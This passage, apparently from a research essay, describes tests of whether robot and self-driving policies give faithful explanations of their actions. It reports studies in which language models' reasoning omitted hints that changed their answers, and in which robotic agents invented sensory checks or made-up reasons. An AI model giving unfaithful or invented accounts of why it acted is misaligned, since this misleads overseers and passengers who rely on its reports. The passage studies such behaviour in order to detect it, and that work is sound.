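A policy can pass a swap test and still give poor reasons for what it actually did. To check those reasons, the tester has to know at least one true cause of the action. The tester can make sure of this by adding a cause, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the position of the stockings. For a robot, the added cause might be the side of the table a cup stands on. If changing the side makes the arm reach for the other cup, the explanation should mention the side.

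This test works on reasoning traces as well as retrospective explanations. It requires running the same scene twice, but not access to the policy's internal states.

### Hints in exam questions

Researchers have used this design on language models since at least 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

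In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

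Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that contained one, and Young calculated the mention rate from these alone. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also differed by kind of hint, at 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that appealed to agreement with the user.

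These rates depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for the hints about agreeing with the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06). A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it, although short final answers also have less room for such details. A robot's trace and its retrospective explanation therefore need separate scores.

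Whether the hint helps may matter even more. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If robot policies are similar, a tester who uses only cues that make the robot fail will overestimate how often its explanations mention the cues that influence it.

### Running the test with two cups

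For the cup task, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a cue and check that the policy can perceive and describe it, for example by asking which cup is on the right.
2. Save the state of the scene and run the policy with and without the cue, keeping the random seed and everything else the same.
3. Run a second set of pairs with a trivial change in place of the cue, such as moving both cups two millimetres in the same direction.
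4. Pick out the pairs in which the arm's choice followed the cue.
5. Have raters who don't know which pairs those are mark whether each explanation gives the cue as a reason.
6. Only then ask the policy directly whether the cue made a difference.

Only the explanations from the fourth step can fail by leaving out the cue.

Position is the easiest cue to change, but both cups have to stay equally far from the gripper, or "it was closer" may be a true reason. Lighting can work if a lamp brightens one cup while leaving both easy to recognise. The tester could also put a red sponge on the table in one run and a blue one in the other, to see whether the arm tends to take the cup of the same colour. To vary the instruction, the tester might add an irrelevant remark, such as "the towel is red", before "pick up a cup".

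As in the swap test, the tester should first check that the policy can name the cue when the cue is a proper reason for its choice, for example by telling the policy to take the cup under the lamp.

Suppose the tester exchanges the cups' places in 200 pairs of runs. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the arm takes the same colour both times, its choice followed colour. If it takes the cup on the same side both times, its choice followed position, which happens in 80 pairs. The tester picks one explanation at random from each pair:

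| | Gives position as a reason | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice followed position | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Choice followed colour | 12 | 108 | 120 |

The mention rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, with a 95% interval of 5.2% to 18.5%. "I took the cup on the right" doesn't count as a mention, because it describes the choice without giving a reason.

The policy also gives position as a reason in 10% of the pairs where the choice followed colour, so its explanations carry no information about whether position mattered. A tester who counted omitting position as a failure in all 200 pairs would wrongly fail 108 explanations in the bottom row.

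The trivial change matters because a policy with no clear preference can switch cups after almost any disturbance. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because a slightly different image gives slightly different probabilities, and the same random number can then select a different word or movement. If moving both cups two millimetres changes the arm's choice of colour in 30 of another 200 pairs, position probably accounts for only about 50 of the 80 switches. Even if all eight mentions came from those 50 pairs, the mention rate would be 16%.

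A trace that omits the cue can still influence the action. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that hints which changed a language model's answer without appearing in its reasoning still had a subtle, cumulative effect on that reasoning, and that the effect persisted after the hint was removed. Similarly, placing the red cup on the right might lead a robot policy to write that the red cup is easier to grasp.

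To check whether position affects the action through the trace, the tester can take the trace from the run with the red cup on the right and insert it into the run with the red cup on the left. If the arm now takes the red cup, position affected the action through the trace, even though the trace never mentioned it. Such a trace helps produce the action but gives the wrong reason for it.

### Noise, fog and darkness

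A camera problem can also act as a hidden cause. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips with clean images and again with eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkening, and brightening. They kept the random seed fixed and compared each disturbed output with the clean one.

The reasoning trace changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. In those cases the trajectory differed from the clean one by an average of 21.8 metres, 5.3 times the average of 4.1 metres when the trace stayed the same. These distances are larger than the typical gap at a single point, because the measure adds up the squared differences over all 64 points of the trajectory before taking the square root. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical gap of about 2.7 metres per point when the trace changed and 0.5 metres when it did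 not.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that this is only a correlation, because the disturbed images could have changed the trace and the trajectory separately. Stronger disturbances changed more traces and moved the trajectories further. In some clips, several manoeuvres may also be reasonable, so a small disturbance could easily change both outputs.

The link between explanation and trajectory was weakest when the images were most degraded. In light fog, trajectories moved 13.5 times as far when the explanation changed as when it did not, but under the heaviest noise the ratio was only 2.7. That noise moved the trajectory by an average of 8.6 metres, or about 1.1 metres per point, even when the explanation stayed word for word the same.

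Keeping the clean trace fixed while disturbing the images would help separate the two explanations. If the disturbance acts through the words, the trajectory should stay close to the clean one. In the insertions by Nguyen and colleagues, replacing R1's trace barely changed its planned path, which suggests that the trajectory mostly would not stay close.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared runs with and without a trace. Across clean and disturbed images, the average distance from the human driver's path was 2.06 metres with a trace and 2.33 metres without one. But they suppressed the trace by limiting the model to a single token, which removes computation as well as content, and they acknowledge that this control is incomplete. The comparison also doesn't test whether changing the trace's wording changes the path.

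None of these measurements is a mention rate, because a trace can change without naming the disturbance. With corrupted images, R1 still wrote that the lane ahead was clear, in the same confident wording. NVIDIA designed its training data to avoid irrelevant conditions such as sunny weather, so R1 may have been trained on few examples that give visibility as a reason. That would explain the omission, but a passenger reading the trace would still not learn that fog had affected the car.

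The blurring test by Mayumu and colleagues has the same limitation. In 38 of their 265 outputs, R1's trajectory changed while its text stayed identical, which they call a silent failure. When the text also changed, it did not necessarily mention the blur.

### Hazards painted into the road

Unlike the cue in the stocking experiment, a hazard is something a good explanation ought to name. For their hazard test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint each hazard into an otherwise unchanged front camera image. Each hazard had to be one that could plausibly have appeared after the previous two seconds of driving.

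Gemini also judged the results. It received the images before and after the edit, the policy's output for each, and plots and a table comparing the two trajectories. The prompt did not identify the hazard, so Gemini had to find it by comparing the images. It scored the text, the trajectory and the consistency of the whole response from 0 to 2. Only a 2 counted as a success, so vague text or an unclear change of path counted as a failure.

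By this standard, the combined success rate was 7.6% for the critic-trained policy and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Scored separately, the trained policy's trajectory responded properly in 21 of the 66 scenes and its text in 12. Even if all 12 were among the 21, its mention rate would be only 57%.

Foutter and colleagues call the result directional, meaning that it suggests which policy responds better but doesn't measure how well either drives. None of the policies had seen AI-generated images in training, so the painting itself might have affected their output. No human driver had been recorded reacting to the painted hazard, so Gemini's judgement was the only standard. A useful control would be to paint in something that calls for no reaction, such as a postbox on the pavement, and measure how much the trajectory changes.

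### Visible objects that make no difference

Driving policies can also make the reverse error, where an explanation names a cause that had no effect, because a street contains many things that sound like reasons to slow down. *CausalDriveBench* (September 2026) distinguishes objects that matter from those that are only visible. In its example, a car drives through a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and another car parked at the roadside. The light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian is dormant because the car would react if the pedestrian stepped into the road. The parked car is a distractor because it has no plausible influence on the moving car.

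The definition of an active object $X$ is

$$\text{active}(X) \iff S(G) \neq S(G^{-X}).$$

Here $G$ is the scene, $G^{-X}$ is the same scene with $X$ absent for the past two seconds, and $S$ is the car's resulting speed, acceleration and change of heading. A dormant object is one that could become active within half a second by making a single move. A distractor is neither active nor dormant.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes. Random guessing would score 45.8%. The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%, while Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%. Answers that the scoring program could not parse counted as wrong, so Alpamayo may have lost some points because of formatting.

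On average, the ten driving models were 6.8 points less accurate on questions about distractors than on questions about active objects, while the three general models were 6.5 points more accurate on distractors. *CausalDriveBench* interprets this as a bias, acquired in driving training, towards treating conspicuous objects as causes. On one type of question, which tests whether a model can reject an irrelevant object in view, Alpamayo 1.5 was right 16.7% of the time and Cosmos-Reason-2 69.8%. Alpamayo is built on a model from the Cosmos-Reason family, so it may have lost much of this ability during driving training.

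These scores measure how well a model understands the scene, not how faithfully it explains its own behavior. The labels concern the car in the recording, which a person was driving, and nobody could check them by removing an object from the street and repeating the drive. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the scenes, most often by relabeling a supposed cause as a distractor. If Alpamayo slows down for a parked van that the benchmark labels a distractor, an explanation that names the van would be marked wrong even though it is faithful to the policy.

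*CausalDriveBench* also tests whether trajectories respond when a prompt describes a change to the scene. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8% of 1,000 cases and stayed essentially the same in 34%. However, the images didn't change, so a policy that didn't respond to the prompt may have relied on the camera images instead.

### Removing the cause that the policy names

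To detect the reverse error, the tester applies the benchmark's definition to the policy itself by removing the object the policy named and running the policy again. Suppose the arm takes the red cup and the policy writes that a sponge is in the way of the blue one. The tester restores the starting state, removes the sponge and lets the policy write a new trace. Reusing the old trace would invalidate the test, because its mention of a sponge might steer the arm away from the blue cup even with no sponge on the table.

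The tester also needs to remove something the policy did not name, such as a spoon of similar size at a similar distance. The effect of the named object $X$, compared with a control object $Y$, is then

$$R_X = P(\text{switch} \mid do(\text{remove } X)) - P(\text{switch} \mid do(\text{remove } Y)).$$

In an invented example, the policy's explanation names the sponge as the cause in 100 runs. The arm switches to the blue cup in 14 of them when the tester removes the sponge and in 11 when the tester removes the spoon. $R_X$ is 0.03, plus or minus about 0.09 if the two sets of runs are independent. These results show no sign that the sponge affected the arm's choice, though a modest effect remains possible. With recorded images, the tester can paint over the named object and, as the control, a similar unnamed object.

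This test can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same action. If a car stops at a red light behind another stopped car, removing either the light or the other car still leaves a good reason to stop, so an explanation that names only one will look false. The tester should also remove both, then restore each one alone. If the policy drives on when both are gone but stops for either one alone, each is a sufficient cause, and the explanation was incomplete rather than wrong.

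Driving policies raise a further problem because they take their own recent motion as an input. If the car began braking for a pedestrian a second ago, deleting the pedestrian from the images leaves the braking in the motion record, and the policy may keep slowing down because of it. The pedestrian would then seem to have no effect. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this by starting the run before the pedestrian comes into view.

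Some named causes are not objects. Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's traces were among the least reliable when they cited the intended route (11 of 25 passed) or the lanes and their markings (44 of 82). A tester can't remove a route from a scene, but can change the navigation instruction or redraw the markings and check whether the trajectory changes to match.

Foutter and colleagues' image pairs give some evidence about the reverse error, because each original image shows the same scene without the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's text properly identified the hazard in 11 of 65 scenes, but the text and trajectory were both successful in only 3. In up to 8 scenes, therefore, the text named a hazard that had no clear and appropriate effect on the planned path. In one of these, the text described yielding to a cyclist, but the planned path involved steering without slowing down.

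## What each result shows, and how far the comparison with people holds

A policy can fail one of these tests for several reasons, and a pass is often weaker evidence than it seems. The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results supports, provided that the controls worked.

| Result | The most it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text and action often disagree | The text is a poor guide to the action | The text may still influence the action |
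| Text and action agree, but replacing the text with its opposite does not change the action | Both come from a common cause, or from a decision made before the first word | The stated reason may still be true |
| The action is the same with and without the trace | The policy did not need to write the trace to act this way | It may follow a trace when it has one |
| The action changes in the direction that the replaced text calls for | The meaning of the text influences the action in scenes like the one tested | The stated manoeuvre may matter while the stated reason does not |
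| Replaced text changes the action, but the explanation omits a hidden cue that also changes it | The text is one cause of the action and an incomplete account of the others | The policy may be unable to name the cue |
| The policy accepts a swapped action with its trace in view | It did not use the record in front of it | It may have misread the record or gone along with the tester |
| The policy accepts swapped actions with the trace removed, as often as a fresh copy does | Its answers show no sign of information about its own choice | That information may still exist in its internal states |
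| Removing the cause that the policy named changes nothing | The named cause was not necessary for the action | A second sufficient cause may have hidden its effect |

Each result also holds only for scenes like the ones tested. Alpamayo 1.5 followed inserted text on an empty road but ignored it when a stopped car filled the lane, so calling the policy faithful makes little sense without describing the scene.

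No single row establishes confabulation. The best evidence would be that a hidden cue changes the arm's choice, the policy gives some other reason, and removing the thing it named does not change the choice. The policy must also be able to name the cue when the instruction makes that cue the proper reason.

The swap test and the hidden-cause test detect different errors. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, illustrate the difference with a girl called Anna. In one case, she picks chocolate ice cream because her sister did, but explains that chocolate is her favourite flavour. She knows what she chose but is wrong about why. In the other, she asks for chocolate, her mother mishears and praises her choice of vanilla, and Anna explains that vanilla is more delicate. Here it is unclear whether she knows what she chose. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett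 would reserve the word "confabulation" for the first case, the kind of error the hidden-cause test can reveal. A policy might correctly identify the red cup as the one it took and still misstate why it took it, so a good score on swap trials does not guarantee good explanations.

### Other explanations for a failed test

Anna might also defend vanilla just to avoid contradicting her mother. Policies trained to follow instructions could defer in the same way, as the language models in Wu's experiments usually did when told that the other answer was much better. To check a robot for this, the tester can leave the trace in view and ask neutrally which cup the arm took. If the policy answers "red" but defends the blue cup when asked why it took the blue one, it had the correct information from the trace and deferred to the question.

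Changing a model's internal states can also make it more likely to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted concepts in the internal states of the language model Qwen3-235B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. As a control, they asked questions whose answer was clearly "no". At one setting, the model answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so this bias did not fully explain those answers. A tester who transplants cached states into a robot policy needs similar control questions to measure the bias.

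A policy may answer questions about its actions fluently even when it cannot answer them correctly. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) examined robotic agents in situations where they should have declined to answer or act. In 88 cases the agent invented a sensory check that it could not perform, such as moving closer to listen for buzzing. In another 90 it replaced an unclear target with something that looked similar, such as a toy apple. An invented reason for taking a cup may be the same kind of output, produced because the policy has no tendency to answer that it cannot tell. This overlaps with what doctors call confabulation in patients, who also fill gaps with invention. To distinguish the two, a tester can check whether the policy answers correctly when it has the information.

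A policy that has lost the record of its choice and one that has the record but doesn't use it give the same answers on swap trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests a way to distinguish them. In its experiments, simple classifiers trained only on a model's input predicted labels derived from the model's internal states as accurately as the model itself did. For the cups, a tester could train one classifier on the images and text available when the policy answers, and another on those plus the policy's cached states. If only the second can predict which cup the arm took, the cached states contain a record of the choice. A policy that has such a record but accepts swapped recordings as often as a fresh copy does would be the closest robotic equivalent of a person who doesn't notice that a face has been exchanged. If neither classifier can predict the cup, the policy probably had no record to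 overlook, though a classifier can also miss information that is there.

The last and most charitable alternative is that a policy may write a trace that would normally guide its action, then fail to carry it out. When Foutter and colleagues painted a cyclist into a driving scene, a planner trained only for accurate trajectories wrote that it should slow down but produced a trajectory that sped up. A driver who means to brake but hits the accelerator has not made up a reason. Because this kind of failure looks the same from outside as a made-up reason, the tester has to restore that moment and run it repeatedly with the same trace, then with an opposite one. If the path usually follows the text, the mismatch was a failure of execution. If the text makes no difference, the policy had no working plan to carry out. Many of the mismatches that Yu and colleagues found in Alpamayo 1.5 could therefore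 be failures of execution, because other experiments show that its text does influence its path.

### Written records, timing and chance

The human experiments depend on memory, but a policy may keep an exact written record of its choice and can then detect a swap by rereading it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, raise a deeper problem, which is that a language model in effect starts afresh at every turn and takes its past from the text of the conversation. If it were given another model's conversation, it would carry on as if it had written the earlier replies. A policy that accepts a recording of the blue cup may therefore be accepting it as it would any record it receives, whereas people do not usually mistake a stranger's diary for their own.

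A defender of the analogy can reply that human memory also makes mistakes and is influenced by social pressure, as Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge. The tester can also remove the text but keep the cached states, which leaves the policy with something like a memory but no written record. This is a good reply for policies that retain such states. If a policy retains nothing, accepting the blue cup resembles amnesia more than choice blindness.

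The difference in timing is harder to remove. Experimenters ask people for reasons after the choice, but a policy writes its trace before it acts. The nearest human equivalent is working on paper. When someone adds up a bill in writing and pays the total, the page shows how they reached it because they used the page to work it out. They need no insight into their own mind. A trace that guides the action is faithful in the same way. Choice blindness is therefore a poor model for traces, though a much better one for retrospective explanations. Traces written in the middle of a task are an intermediate case, since a car may already be braking when the policy writes that it will brake.

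Chance also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the policy takes the red cup in 60% of runs and the blue cup in 40%, depending only on the random seed. The tester picks runs at random and swaps half of the recordings. Then 20% of all trials show a genuine blue choice ($0.5 \times 0.4$) and 30% show a blue cup that replaced a red one ($0.5 \times 0.6$). So 40% of the blue recordings are genuine, and a policy with accurate information about how often it takes each cup, but no record of this run, should give "that was me" a probability of 40%. (If the tester picks equal numbers of red and blue originals, as the swap design requires, the figure is 50%.) A policy that accepts a swapped blue recording is wrong about what happened but right that it often takes the blue cup. If it took the blue cup in only 2% of runs, it would probably be wrong about both what happened and what it usually does.

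Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett make a related distinction for people. In a choice error, someone is wrong about what they chose. In a choice change, the manipulation has altered their choice, and they correctly report what they now prefer without realising that it changed. A tester can look for both in a robot by letting it choose again with the swapped recording still in its input. If it now takes the blue cup in 80% of runs instead of 40%, the recording has changed what it tends to choose, and its reasons for preferring blue may be accurate from then on. The change disappears when the tester restores the saved state, whereas in people it can last a week or more.

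### When different parts speak and act

In some robots, one network produces the explanation and another moves the arm. These robots can be compared with split-brain patients, whose speaking hemisphere explains an action that the other hemisphere started. A swap test on such a robot may reveal little, because the network that produces the explanation did not make the choice and can only base its explanation on its own input.

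The separation can also arise inside a single network, even in one like G0.5, which outputs its plan and its movements as one stream of tokens. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk traced how information about which hand the instruction names reaches each kind of output. They copied in internal signals from a run whose instruction named the other hand, and measured how much of the resulting change each type of layer could reproduce. The attention layers, which draw on earlier tokens, reproduced 84% of the change in the plan's words and 37% of the change in the movement tokens. The recurrent layers, which carry a running memory, reproduced 47% and 100%, respectively. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two routes overlap. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk call this a verbal-motor dissociation.

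The split is only partial, and its origin is unclear. The language model on which G0.5 is probably based followed a forced written plan in 96% of prompts on a text task, while G0.5's reach followed one in 6% of cases. Training on robot data may have separated the routes, or reaching may depend less on words than a text task does. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, because G0.5 could not do the text task.

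The analogy with split-brain patients also has limits. Their speaking hemisphere developed while connected to the acting one and had spent years explaining a body that it partly controlled. A robot's language network may never have received a signal from the network that moves the arm. Still, the experiments on patients suggest a better test than a swap, which is to give information only to the part that acts and then question the part that speaks. A tester could exchange G0.5's recurrent memory so that the other arm reaches, as Palnitkar and Kurdydyk did, and then ask the policy why it used that arm, though this requires a version of the policy that can answer questions.

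### What the analogy is good for

The best argument for borrowing from choice blindness is that it can test explanations that other tests miss. Editing a trace before the robot acts shows whether the words influence the action. Editing a retrospective explanation can't change what the arm already did, so the tester has to change what the policy is explaining or control one of the action's causes. Psychologists have spent decades working out how to do both.

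Such experiments also need catch trials, in which nothing has happened, and a measured false-alarm rate. Without them, a policy that objects on every trial would seem to have perfect self-knowledge. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes both controls directly from research on perception.

Researchers can even use ideas about people to predict how models fail. Lederman and Mahowald compared their results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human self-knowledge. Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of usable trials, depending on the layer where they planted the concept, and in none of 30 trials without one. But it named the right concept in at most 14%, and about three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The model seems to have detected something unusual and then made up what it was.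 Even when it answered "no", the odds of "yes" in its middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials with nothing planted. This resembles the result for people whose pupils widened at swaps they did not report. A tester should therefore score separately whether a robot policy detects that something is wrong with a recording and whether it can identify what is wrong.

The strongest argument against the analogy concerns belief. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that patients who confabulate are not lying, because they believe their explanations. It suggests that language models may produce only something structurally similar, plausible text that is disconnected from the real causes. The usual condition that a confabulator does not intend to deceive excludes people who lie, but a policy with no intentions meets it automatically, as a broken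 thermometer would. If "confabulation" means only that a stated reason is wrong and nobody meant to deceive, the term no longer describes anything psychological.

One reply is to look for something that acts like a belief. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a 2018 experiment by Strandberg and colleagues in which people received false feedback about their political views. Those who gave reasons for the false view shifted towards it much more than those who only acknowledged it. Suppose a robot policy justifies the choice of a blue cup by writing that its handle faced the gripper. The tester can leave that explanation in the policy's input and check whether, in new scenes, it favours cups whose handles face the gripper more than a copy that saw the same recording but gave no reason. If it does, the explanation is at least acting like a belief. If it doesn't, calling the explanation confabulation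 may suggest a mental life for which there is no evidence.

The objection is right about the word, but it does not undermine the tests. A tester can report that the policy gave a reason that played no part in its action, which is what an engineer or a passenger needs to know, without deciding what the policy believes.

### Whether models introspect at all

Researchers also disagree about whether "introspection" applies to language models, partly because they define it differently. Suppose a policy correctly answers that it took the red cup. Comșa and Shanahan would call the answer introspective if it accurately described an internal state and that state helped cause the answer. When Google's Gemini inferred its own sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it had just written, they counted this as introspection because the temperature had shaped the sentence. They didn't count Gemini's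 account of how it wrote a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no way to do that, and was most likely imitating how people describe writing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this definition too weak. They require introspection to give more reliable information about the model than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. The temperature case fails this test because another model can read the same sentence and guess equally well. A robot policy that finds the red cup by rereading its trace fails for the same reason, but one that uses its cached states to do better than a fresh copy might pass.

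*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds the stricter condition that the model must represent its own state as a state, rather than merely react to it. Its example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The rule would be accurate and use information that no outsider had, but it would not monitor itself. Accuracy alone therefore cannot establish introspection in this sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly argues for evidence about the mechanism that produces a report.

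*Can LLMs Introspect?* also weakens the evidence from planted concepts. It includes trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with no change to its internal states. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish it from the prompt's influence. They may have been detecting any oddity, not tampering specifically. The same could happen with the cups, so a tester needs some genuine recordings with an irrelevant oddity, such as a new tablecloth. If the policy denies making the choices in those recordings as often as in the swapped ones, its denials are not evidence that it remembers its choice.

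Lindsey concludes, more favourably, that current models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. Made-up reports on some occasions do not rule out genuine ones on others, and the same is true of robots. A policy that accepts most swapped actions might still give grounded reasons for some of its real ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. That seems right for language models, but there is very little evidence either way for models that control robots.

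For most practical purposes, the weakest definition is enough. A passenger who wants to know why the car stopped needs an accurate answer that depends on what stopped it, but the car does not need any special access to itself to give one. Song and colleagues' stricter test matters when someone has to choose between asking the policy and asking an outside model. If the outside model explains the stop just as well from the camera recording, asking the policy has no advantage.

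### Traces that guide the action also pass on mistakes

When a trace guides a robot's actions, errors in the trace can cause wrong actions. Nguyen and colleagues call this the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its driving, so a false statement that the road is clear could make it hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. In their view, ORION is robust to errors in its text, but the text does not explain its driving.

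That overrates ORION. In the same experiments, replacing its text with one repeated word shortened its planned path more than coherent text did. Text can evidently affect a robot even when its meaning has no influence, which leaves the developer with an unpredictable input and no explanation. A policy is safe from errors in its text only if the text has no effect on its actions.

If a policy's reasoning text affects its actions, correcting the text can also change what it does. Karnik and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a monitor can detect and correct bad reasoning and whether the correction improves the action. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left on a yellow arrow because its trace cited the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers replaced the trace with one that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the car's planned path slowed towards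 a stop. The best of six sampled paths was then an average of 2.02 metres from the recorded path, down from 8.83 metres. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning could also be corrected, but this did little to improve its performance.

Correcting traces automatically introduces some errors and takes time. Karnik and colleagues' method repaired 76.1% of Alpamayo's incorrect traces but spoiled 5.6% of its correct ones. About three quarters of the traces were correct to begin with, so the method repaired roughly 18 and spoiled roughly 4 in every 100. In a policy that follows its text, each spoiled trace could cause a new driving error. The method also took about 2.3 seconds per planning step on a powerful graphics processor. A car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time, so the method would have to be much faster to protect a moving car.

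Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how far text can influence decisions that affect safety. For example, a developer might let the trace slow the car but never override braking for a visible obstacle. This would have prevented the crashes with pedestrians in their experiment, provided that the system that brakes for obstacles detected them. But whenever the limit took effect, the trace would be an unreliable explanation, and the car would need to report that something other than its stated reasoning had made it brake.

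A trace that doesn't influence an action may still name the action's true cause, but nothing in the policy's design ensures that it does. To show that it does, the developer would have to test each kind of claim by removing the named causes and running the policy again.
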